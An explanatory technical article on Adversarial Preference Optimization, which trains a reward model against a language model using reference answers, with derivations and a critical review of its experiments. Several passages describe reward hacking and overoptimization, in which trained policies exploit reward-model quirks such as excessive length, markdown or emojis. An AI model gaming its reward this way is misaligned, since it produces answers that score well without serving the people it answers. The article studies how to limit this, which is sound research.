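# Adversarial Preference Optimization: training the reward model and the language model against each other

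## Why a reward model becomes less accurate as training proceeds

Adversarial Preference Optimization (APO) is a method for training a language model on human preferences. It alternates between training the model that writes the answers and retraining the model that scores them, to keep the scores accurate as the answers change. Pengyu Cheng and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab proposed it in a November 2023 preprint, *Adversarial Preference Optimization*. The conference version is Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue. Anchored Preference Optimization and Automatic Prompt Optimization are different methods with the same abbreviation.

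### Training on human preferences

APO is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a model that continues text into one that answers people well. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. This produces a policy, a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. They then sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Each judgement gives them a preference pair. They train a second network, the reward model, on many of these pairs to give a single score to a prompt and response.

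To get from pairwise choices to single scores, RLHF borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers response $y^w$ to response $y^l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the choice people actually made:

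$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. The loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses that appear in none of the pairs.

In the last stage the policy trains to earn high scores while staying near a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

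$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models are identical, and β sets how heavily training penalizes divergence.

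The usual algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), but Cheng and colleagues found it too slow for their computing resources and used three simpler methods. Rejection sampling (RJS) draws several responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy to imitate it. RRHF adds a ranking loss that penalizes the policy for giving a lower-scoring response more probability than a higher-scoring one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), in its original form, has no separate reward model. It uses $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss, so training on a pair raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. In the APO experiments, a reward model still scores the sampled responses on which DPO trains.

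### When the responses change

The reward model trains on comparisons of responses from an early policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of responses that those comparisons didn't include.

Suppose the first policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and within this range people prefer the longer answer because it covers more. A reward model can rank every pair in this data correctly with a simple rule of one point for every 50 words. As the policy trains against this rule, its answers get longer. A 600-word answer scores 12 points, while a good 150-word answer scores 3. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this 9-point difference into a preference probability above 99.9%, though a reader may well prefer the shorter answer. The reward model's parameters haven't changed, but it is now much less accurate on the answers it has to score. This loss of accuracy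 can be called reward-model drift.

The numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as an example, and reports that trained policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock word sequences among the other cues that policies exploit.

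Drift harms the reward model's accuracy more than a random change of inputs would, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, both those that are good and those the reward model overrates. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the optimization itself changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

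### Why more of the same data does not help

One might hope that a large enough set of preference pairs would cure this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that in general it would not. Write $\pi^1$ for the first policy and $\pi^i$ for the policy after some updates. Let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs that come from policy π and carry human labels. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi^1$, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi^i$. Then, by the definition of $\theta^*$,

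$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

Standard RLHF estimates $\theta^\circ$ because all its pairs come from $\pi^1$, but the update at step *i* requires $\theta^*$. The two are equal while the policy is still $\pi^1$, which is typically only the first step. After that, extra pairs from $\pi^1$ bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$ rather than $\theta^*$. This error carries over into the policy's updates, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

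The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If some setting did, it would have the lowest loss on every policy's responses, and enough data would remove the problem. In the length example, suppose that people like answers better as they grow to 200 words and less after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The best line slopes up for short answers and down for long ones, so a million more pairs of short answers would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise. A more flexible reward model could fit a curve, but a finite set of short answers would give little indication of where the curve should turn. That failure comes from limited data and would occur even if the assumption were false.

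The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues show a gap in a toy problem, where the policy picks points on a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a network with a single hidden layer of four units. The network ranks pairs of points accurately around the first policy. As the policy moves, the network's accuracy falls quickly, and the policy's true reward rises at first and then falls. A network this small could hardly fit such a surface, so the assumption is built into the toy problem, and we can't infer from it how fast a large reward model would lose accuracy.

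*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that held up during training. In its runs, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps against a reward based on a judge's calibrated probabilities. The experimenters checked all 25,600 sampled answers from one run against an answer key that the reward never used. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the reward never overrated the policy's answers on average. However, the run was short, and its tasks had right answers, which makes them easier to score than which of two replies people would prefer.

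### What Gao and colleagues measured

People had often noticed that too much training against a reward model makes a policy worse, an effect known as overoptimization. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured it in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while recording both scores. The proxy score kept rising during optimization, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

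They described the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the distance between the first policy and the optimized one:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The left formula is for reinforcement learning, and the right one is for best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions then held at *n* = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β. They attribute the β term mostly to drift, meaning responses outside the proxy's training data, and part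 of the shortfall in α to ordinary noise in the proxy's scores.

The gold model stands in for human judgment. Its labels contained no noise, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what people mark as better and what they really want. But overoptimization also occurs in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, and the formula halves the error of a quadratic fit.

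### Holding the policy back, or asking people again

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective offers some protection against this loss of accuracy without requiring new data. It discourages the policy from moving far from the reference, and a policy that stays close keeps producing responses like those in the preference pairs. But the penalty applies to every departure from the reference, including improvements, and it does not correct the reward model's errors.

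Studies disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Gao and colleagues found that it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the first policy, so it acted like stopping training early. They warned that this could depend on their settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) saw a larger benefit in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a chatbot dataset, and a judge preferred its answers to reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with a tuned one. They stopped training early in both cases, so the penalty had a benefit beyond that of early stopping. When they dropped the KL penalty and discouraged large gradients instead, the figure rose to 59.2%, which fits the complaint that the KL penalty also blocks useful learning.

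How far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends only weakly on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, match the formula closely. *K* should therefore grow in proportion to log *M*, which means that a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million to double *K*. However, the theorem assumes that the pairs were chosen without any information about the rewards. This holds for a dataset collected once, before training, but not when people compare responses from a policy that earlier rounds of feedback have improved.

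Collecting such comparisons is the expensive way to keep a reward model accurate, and Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes it at full scale. Annotators worked in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons on responses from its latest chat models, reasoning that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without them. It trained five successive versions with RLHF and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times the size of Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, which supplied the preference pairs for the APO experiments. Meta also kept a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. When Meta checked its reward model against a more general one, it saw no sign that its own had diverged from human preferences. Meta suggests that the repeated updates may be the reason, but did not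 test this.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much repeated rounds help. If a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a reward model trained on fresh labels for each round, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than after a single round. Going from one round to two therefore raises the score as much as going from four to eight, though every round needs its own batch of labels. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues left open how well either assumption holds. Huang and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to retrain a full reward model at every iteration, and Cheng and colleagues note that waiting for annotators slows the process.

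The reward model needs those annotators only to label the better response in pairs that include the policy's current responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama avoid the expense by reweighting the old pairs. Cheng and colleagues make new pairs by matching the policy's latest response with a fixed reference answer. They assume the reference answer is better, so no annotator has to compare the two. The method still needs a source of reference answers, but it can reuse the same ones in every round. The question behind APO is whether a reward model can be kept up to date in this way, without any new preference labels.

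## How to set up and run the adversarial training

APO treats the policy and the reward model as opponents in a game with a single objective. Write $g(y\mid x)$ for the distribution of the fixed reference answers, or golden responses. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* then states the game as

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim g}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

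$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]<\eta_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big[P\,\|\,Q_r\big]<\eta_2$$

The top line is the average score of the policy's responses minus the average score of the golden responses. Training the policy raises this difference by making high-scoring responses more likely. Training the reward model lowers it by scoring the policy's responses further below the golden ones.

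The first constraint is the usual limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. The second keeps $Q_r$, the preference probability that the reward model predicts through the Bradley–Terry formula, close to *P*, the probability that people prefer one response to another. Without this second constraint, the reward model could widen the difference using any feature that separates golden responses from the policy's, such as a favorite opening phrase, whether or not people care about it.

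### Earlier adversarial methods

The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a discriminator that tries to tell real examples from generated ones. In the original GAN, the discriminator judges one example at a time. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed a discriminator that estimates the probability that a real example is more realistic than a random generated one. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives the loss as $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(C(x_r)-C(x_g))]$, where *C* is the discriminator's score for a real or a generated example. APO uses the same loss, with golden responses as the real examples.

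*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) uses a difference between average scores, as APO's objective does. It also limits how steeply the score can change between similar inputs, a limit called a Lipschitz condition. Under this limit, the largest possible difference measures the distance between the real and generated distributions. APO doesn't limit its reward model this way, so its objective only resembles that distance, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

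*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to policies. GAIL trains a discriminator to distinguish an expert's actions from the policy's, and uses the discriminator's output as the reward. In APO, golden responses take the place of the expert's actions. However, GAIL doesn't constrain its discriminator to agree with human preferences, because its purpose is to copy the expert.

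### The steps of a round

Cheng and colleagues split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into about 20,000 prompts for training the reward model and 66,000 for training the policy. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Collect one golden response for each of the 20,000 reward-training prompts. This happens once, before the first round.
2. Sample four responses from the current policy to each of the same prompts, and pair each sample with the golden response. This makes about 80,000 pairs, all with the golden response marked as better.
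3. Train the reward model on these pairs and on the original human preference pairs.
4. Sample four responses from the policy to each of the other 66,000 prompts, and score them with the new reward model.
5. Hold the reward model fixed and update the policy on the scored samples with RJS, RRHF or DPO.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated policy, keeping the same golden responses and human pairs.

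The golden responses came mostly from GPT-4. About 5,000 calls failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules, so the experimenters filled in one of three stock refusals at random. When GPT-4 refused without explanation, they asked it "why?" to get one. For the 1,700 prompts that still had no reply, they used the better response from the human data.

In the standard version, each round trains a new reward model from the pretrained LLaMA-7B, for one pass over the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Policy training continues from the previous round's policy, with a learning rate that falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then 9 × 10⁻⁷. A variant also continues training the previous round's reward model, but in the experiments this led to much larger calibration errors.

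Of the three update methods, DPO, RJS and RRHF, only DPO includes the reference model in its loss, so the other two losses lack the policy's KL constraint. With RJS, the small number of samples limits the change. The best of four responses comes from a distribution whose KL divergence from the sampling policy is at most $\log 4 - 3/4$, or about 0.64. This bound applies to the target of a single round, and the policy can move further over several rounds.

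### The reward model's loss

To train the reward model in step 3, Cheng and colleagues turn the constraint on it into a term of the loss. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q_r] = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_r]$$

The first part depends only on how much people agree with each other, so training the reward model can't change it. On a set of human preference pairs, the second part, with its minus sign, is the Bradley–Terry loss. Keeping the KL divergence small therefore amounts to keeping the ordinary reward-model loss small. Instead of choosing a limit η₂, the developer adds this loss with a weight β₂:

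$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{\mathrm{gold}})-r(x,y^{s})\big)\big] \;-\; \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{w})-r(x,y^{l})\big)\big]$$

The first average runs over pairs of a golden response $y^{\mathrm{gold}}$ and a policy sample $y^s$. The second, the human-preference term, runs over the human pairs. Because each is an average, drawing more samples per prompt doesn't give the golden pairs more weight.

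The first term also departs from the game's objective by using the Bradley–Terry loss instead of the plain difference between the scores. With a plain difference, every pair pushes its two scores apart equally hard, however far apart they already are, and the reward model can lower its loss without limit by widening the gap. The human pairs restrain this only for responses like those they contain. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient on a gap *d* has size $\sigma(-d)$, which is 0.31 at a gap of 0.8 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect. Cheng and colleagues made the change to stabilize training, and in their ablation the plain difference gave a worse-calibrated reward model.

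Take one pair of each kind and β₂ = 10:

| Pair | Scores | Gap | Loss | Weighted loss | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden response over policy sample | 1.2 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Human-preferred response over the other | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 5.54 | 4.26 |

The total is 5.91, and the human pair has about 14 times as much influence on the update. A factor of 10 comes from β₂, and the rest comes from the smaller gap.

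Golden pairs have more influence when the reward model is badly wrong. If the golden response has 150 words and the policy's has 600, the earlier reward model that gives one point for every 50 words scores them 3 and 12. The gap is −9, the loss is 9.0 and the gradient is almost 1. A human pair in which a 150-word answer is preferred to a 50-word one has a gap of 2 and a weighted gradient of 1.2. The two pairs now have about equal influence, so a flexible reward model can learn to stop rewarding length beyond 150 words while still preferring 150 words to 50.

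The value β₂ = 10 appears only in the first preprint of *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, and the conference version gives no value. In that preprint, each reward model also started from the baseline reward model, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸. The code's README specifies four samples per prompt, as in the paper, and an "APO coefficient" of 0.1. It doesn't specify which term the coefficient multiplies, but the option's name, `apo_loss_coeff`, suggests the golden-pair term. If so, the human pairs still have ten times the weight, and the example's total is 0.59 instead of 5.91. Common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel this tenfold difference in the total. If the coefficient multiplied the human-preference term instead, the golden pairs would have ten times the weight, so anyone reusing the code should check which term it multiplies.

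GPT-4's answers are easy to tell from those of a 7-billion-parameter model by style alone, so a reward model that relied heavily on the golden pairs could learn little besides style. This is a likelier reason for the large β₂ than the one Cheng and colleagues give, which is that golden responses are expensive, so the golden set is smaller in practice and easier to overfit. In their experiments, both sets cover the same 20,000 prompts, and the golden set has more pairs.

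### The claimed identity with ΨPO

Cheng and colleagues also present the golden-pair loss as a special case of ΨPO, a general objective for preference training by Azar and colleagues. In the form given in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the policy maximizes the average of $\Psi(P(y\succ y'\mid x))$ minus a KL penalty. Here *y* comes from the policy, *y′* comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is a function that never decreases. With golden responses as *y′*, the logarithm as Ψ and the reward model's prediction in place of *P*, the average becomes

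$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{s})-r(x,y^{\mathrm{gold}})\big)\big]$$

The paper describes this expression as exactly the golden-pair loss, but the two differ. For the golden pair in the table, the expression is −1.17 and the loss is 0.37. In general, $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$, so the expression and the loss sum to −*d* rather than zero.

Both quantities rise with the sample's score, so a policy that maximized either would move toward higher-scoring responses. In this example, the ΨPO expression rises at a rate of 0.69 and the loss at 0.31. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, because the policy update uses the scores themselves, but it means a result proved for ΨPO needs a separate proof before it applies to APO.

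### What the golden pairs teach

The label on a golden pair records only where each response came from. We can work out what a reward model would learn from these labels alone, with no human-preference term.

Fix a prompt and take any two responses *a* and *b*, with $d = r(a) - r(b)$. They can meet in a golden pair in two ways. With probability $g(a)\,\pi(b)$, *a* is the golden response and *b* the sample, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. With probability $g(b)\,\pi(a)$ it is the other way round, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-d)$. The weighted sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

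$$g(a)\,\pi(b)\,\sigma(-d) = g(b)\,\pi(a)\,\sigma(d)$$

Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^d$, this gives

$$d = \log\frac{g(a)}{\pi(a)} - \log\frac{g(b)}{\pi(b)}$$

One score satisfies this for every pair of responses at once:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{g(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant *c*(*x*) is the same for all responses to a prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, assuming that the reward model can represent any score and that the set of responses is finite, with every response possible under both distributions. A real reward model will only approximate it.

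So the ideal score measures how much more often a response occurs among the golden answers than among the policy's. Suppose 60% of golden answers cite a source, but only 20% of the policy's do. An answer with a source then scores $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ points more than one without, and training makes the policy cite more. When the policy reaches 60%, the difference is zero. If it reaches 90%, the difference is −1.79, and training makes it cite less, even if every reader would prefer answers with a source.

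The game therefore comes to rest when the policy imitates the golden answers. At that point all responses to a prompt have the same score, and the policy has nothing to gain by changing. A KL penalty with weight β moves the resting point back toward the reference model. For a fixed reward, the best policy under the penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Inserting the score above and requiring the policy to reproduce itself gives

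$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; g(y\mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

In theory, the game would settle at a blend of the golden distribution and the reference model, so the penalty doesn't help the policy surpass the golden answers. A few rounds of training may stop well short of this blend or overshoot it.

Ho and Ermon proved a similar result for GAIL's setting, that the learned policy matches the expert exactly if the cost function (a negative reward) can take any form. According to *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019), the drawback is that GAIL learns a non-optimal policy from non-optimal examples. Likewise, APO labels a policy response "worse" even when it is better than the golden one, and training on that pair lowers the response's score.

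Only the human-preference term can correct this, and only for differences that the human pairs contain. Take the policy that cites a source 90% of the time, and suppose that 80% of people prefer an answer with a source. With β₂ = 10, the reward model learns a 75% preference for sources if half of the human pairs compare an answer with a source to one without, which is close to the human figure. If only 1% of the pairs do, it learns a 27% preference, and training still discourages sources. The human pairs come from an early policy, so they are least likely to cover the improvements that a later policy learns.

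Ho and Ermon also consider a restricted game, in which the policy must do better than the expert under every cost function in a chosen class. APO's constraint restricts the class to reward models that agree closely enough with human preferences. If the class contained only people's true reward, the golden answers' average score would be a constant, and the game would reduce to ordinary RLHF with a perfect reward model. If it contained every possible reward model, the game would reduce to imitation. APO lies between the two, depending on β₂ and on how much the human pairs cover.

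The limit also matters more when the policy is close in quality to the golden answers. Cheng and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's responses were good enough to serve as golden answers for 7-billion-parameter models, and their first preprint described the aim as seeing how closely such a model could approach GPT-4. Imitating GPT-4 mostly helps with that aim. But if a developer's policy is already about as good as the source of its golden answers, many of the labels that prefer the golden answers will be wrong.

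### What "no additional annotation" means

The abstract of *Adversarial Preference Optimization* says that the reward model can adapt "without any additional annotation". This is true of each new round. With 20,000 golden responses and four samples per prompt, three rounds produce 240,000 labeled pairs without any work by annotators.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, Adversarial Preference Optimization needs a golden response for every reward-training prompt before it starts. Cheng and colleagues write that golden responses take much more annotation effort than comparisons. If writing one takes as much effort as ten comparisons, a developer could instead collect one new comparison per prompt in each of ten rounds for the same effort. The experiments ran for at most three rounds. The new comparisons would also carry more information, because a person would have judged the policy's current responses.

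Cheng and colleagues avoided most of this cost by using a stronger model to write the golden responses. They did not test human-written golden responses, which they list as a limitation. With either source, once the policy catches up with its golden responses, the developer has to pay for better ones.

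## What the experiments measured and what they show

Cheng and colleagues tested APO in 2023 and 2024 on language models with 7 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. The policy scored higher with APO than without it in all six combinations of two base models and three update methods, though the gains range from negligible to moderate. Most of them come from a single round of training, when the policy has hardly begun to change.

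### Data, models and judges

The prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data are about half helpfulness and half harmlessness. Policy training used 66,000 prompts but not their human labels, so Cheng and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the labeled pairs to validate reward models. Another 4,700 prompts with preference pairs formed the test set.

Because stock refusals replaced GPT-4's failed answers, the "better" response in about a quarter of the golden pairs is one of three fixed texts.

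The base models were Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Alpaca-2, a LLaMA-2-7B model fine-tuned the same way. All runs without APO used the same baseline reward model, which Cheng and colleagues trained on only the 20,000 human pairs.

Two other reward models scored the finished policies. One, here called the HH evaluator, was trained on all 86,000 HH training pairs. The other, the broad evaluator, was trained on those pairs and two other preference sets, WebGPT and GPT4LLM. They agree with the human label on 72.3% and 73.0% of test pairs, respectively. Both probably share some errors with the reward models that trained the policies, because they also start from LLaMA-7B and their data includes the same 20,000 human pairs. They are also fixed, so they can lose accuracy as the policy changes, which is the problem APO is meant to solve.

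GPT-4 served as a third judge. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a win in one order with a tie in the other counted as a win. Human raters also compared answers to 100 test prompts.

### Policy scores after one round

| Base model and method | Broad evaluator, without APO | With APO | HH evaluator, without APO | With APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, RJS | 1.546 | 1.610 | 1.204 | 1.251 |
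| Alpaca, RRHF | 1.719 | 1.988 | 1.338 | 1.543 |
| Alpaca, DPO | 2.345 | 2.614 | 1.842 | 1.916 |
| Alpaca-2, RJS | 1.582 | 1.623 | 1.231 | 1.267 |
| Alpaca-2, RRHF | 2.201 | 2.302 | 1.746 | 1.813 |
| Alpaca-2, DPO | 2.445 | 2.633 | 1.921 | 2.085 |

Before this training, Alpaca scored 1.246 on the broad evaluator and Alpaca-2 scored 1.272. The choice of update method affects the score more than APO does. Switching Alpaca from RJS to DPO adds 0.80 points, while adding APO adds 0.27 to DPO and 0.064 to RJS. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.27 gives a predicted 57% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 0.064 gives 51.6%.

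The size of some gains depends on the evaluator. For Alpaca with DPO, the gain is 0.269 on one and 0.074 on the other. The best APO policy outscores LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's aligned model, on only one of the two evaluators. LLaMA-2-Chat scores 2.801 on the broad evaluator and 1.961 on the HH evaluator.

All twelve differences favor APO, but they are not independent, because every run without APO depends on the same baseline reward model. If that model happened to turn out badly, all six comparisons would favor APO. Cheng and colleagues report one score per policy and no repeated runs.

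For Alpaca-2, "Adversarial Preference Optimization" also reports win rates against the model before preference training. The percentages are too precise to come from 100 prompts, so the judge was presumably GPT-4.

| Method | Win / lose / tie without APO (%) | Win / lose / tie with APO (%) | Change in wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RJS | 35.78 / 20.89 / 43.33 | 36.43 / 21.40 / 42.17 | +0.14 |
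| RRHF | 62.77 / 10.22 / 27.01 | 69.64 / 9.53 / 20.83 | +7.56 |
| DPO | 68.86 / 14.90 / 16.24 | 74.22 / 14.87 / 10.91 | +5.39 |

With RJS the gain is almost zero, because losses rise nearly as much as wins. If GPT-4 judged all the test prompts, the standard error of each change is about 1.5 percentage points. The RRHF and DPO gains are well above that, but the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

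Cheng and colleagues trained one first-round reward model on samples from Alpaca and another on samples from Alpaca-2. According to their results table, each RRHF run used the reward model made for the other base model, and both runs still improved. If the table is correct, the reward model didn't need the policy's own samples to be useful. Alpaca's and Alpaca-2's responses may be similar enough that either set works, or APO may help mainly because the reward model learns from GPT-4's answers what good responses look like in general.

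### Accuracy of the reward model

In the first preprint of *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, APO's reward models continued training from the baseline. In the conference version, they start from the pretrained LLaMA-7B and use a learning rate a hundred times higher. Accuracy is the percentage of human preference pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

| Reward model | Test accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Test calibration error |
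|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, both versions | 63.04 | 63.18 | 0.019 |
| First preprint, APO round 1 | 64.17 | 64.59 | 0.064 |
| First preprint, APO round 2 | 63.95 | 64.38 | 0.067 |
| First preprint, APO round 3 | 64.04 | 64.27 | 0.067 |
| Conference version, APO round 1 | 66.73 | 65.97 | 0.033 |
| Conference version, APO round 2 | 67.07 | 66.26 | 0.025 |
| Conference version, APO round 3 | 67.56 | 66.74 | 0.031 |

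In the conference version, the first round raises test accuracy by 3.7 points. The HH evaluator, trained on about four times as many human pairs as the baseline, is 9.3 points more accurate than the baseline. The golden responses therefore appear to provide about 40% of that gain without more human comparisons.

The evidence that accuracy keeps improving is weaker. Accuracy did not rise over the rounds in the first preprint. In the conference version, test accuracy rises by 0.83 points from round 1 to round 3, but each test accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7. The rise on the validation set is similar, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, changing the base model in round 1 made as much difference as an extra round. The other first-round model, trained on Alpaca-2's samples, already reaches 67.05% on the test set and 66.30% on the validation set, as high as the round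 2 model.

Calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's predicted preference probabilities and the observed frequencies. It rises with APO in both versions, from 0.019 to 0.033 in the first round of the later version. This matters little for the policies in these experiments because RJS, RRHF and DPO use only the order of the scores for each prompt. Multiplying every score by ten would make calibration much worse without changing that order. Calibration would matter more for PPO, which weighs the size of the reward against the KL penalty.

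### What the ablations compare

To isolate the effect of the golden pairs, Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model without them. It reached 63.53% accuracy, which the conference version compares with 66.73% for APO, a difference of 3.2 points. But the 63.53% model dates from the first preprint, with the same accuracy on both sets, and it used the older recipe, which continued training from the baseline at the low learning rate. It should therefore be compared with the first preprint's round 1 model, which reached 64.17%, a gain of 0.64 points.

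The baseline is a closer control for the newer recipe because both start from LLaMA-7B and train for one pass over the data at the same learning rate. The difference between them is the 3.7 points above. However, they don't get the same amount of training. At 64 pairs per update, one pass over 20,000 pairs gives the baseline only about 310 updates. The training command in the code for *Adversarial Preference Optimization* adds the golden data to the human pairs, which probably doubles the number of updates. The command also raises the learning rate gradually over the first 100 updates, nearly a third of the baseline's training. Some of the 3.7 points may therefore come from the extra updates. Training the baseline for a second pass at the full learning rate would help separate their effect from that of the golden data, but Cheng and colleagues don't report such a run.

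Removing the human-preference term has a much clearer effect. Accuracy falls to 56.58%, against 50% for guessing, and calibration error rises to 0.167. Cheng and colleagues judged this reward model too poor to use for training a policy. The result fits the analysis of what golden pairs teach, since a label that records which model wrote a response carries only a little information about human preferences.

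Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss on golden pairs with the plain difference between scores gives 63.94%, which Cheng and colleagues read as evidence for the Bradley–Terry loss. But they don't give that run's learning rate or starting point, and 63.94% would be an ordinary result under the older recipe.

### Three rounds of training

Only RJS ran for three rounds. The first preprint reports its scores with the fixed baseline reward model, with standard APO, and with sequential APO, which continues training the previous round's reward model. The two versions of APO share their first round.

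| Round | Fixed reward model, broad / HH evaluator | Standard APO | Sequential APO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.546 / 1.204 | 1.610 / 1.251 | 1.610 / 1.251 |
| 2 | 1.896 / 1.551 | 1.975 / 1.586 | 2.008 / 1.649 |
| 3 | 2.106 / 1.764 | 2.204 / 1.807 | 1.947 / 1.624 |

Cheng and colleagues write that APO's lead over plain RJS grows with each round. It does on the broad evaluator, from 0.064 to 0.079 to 0.098, but not on the HH evaluator, where it is 0.047, 0.035 and 0.043.

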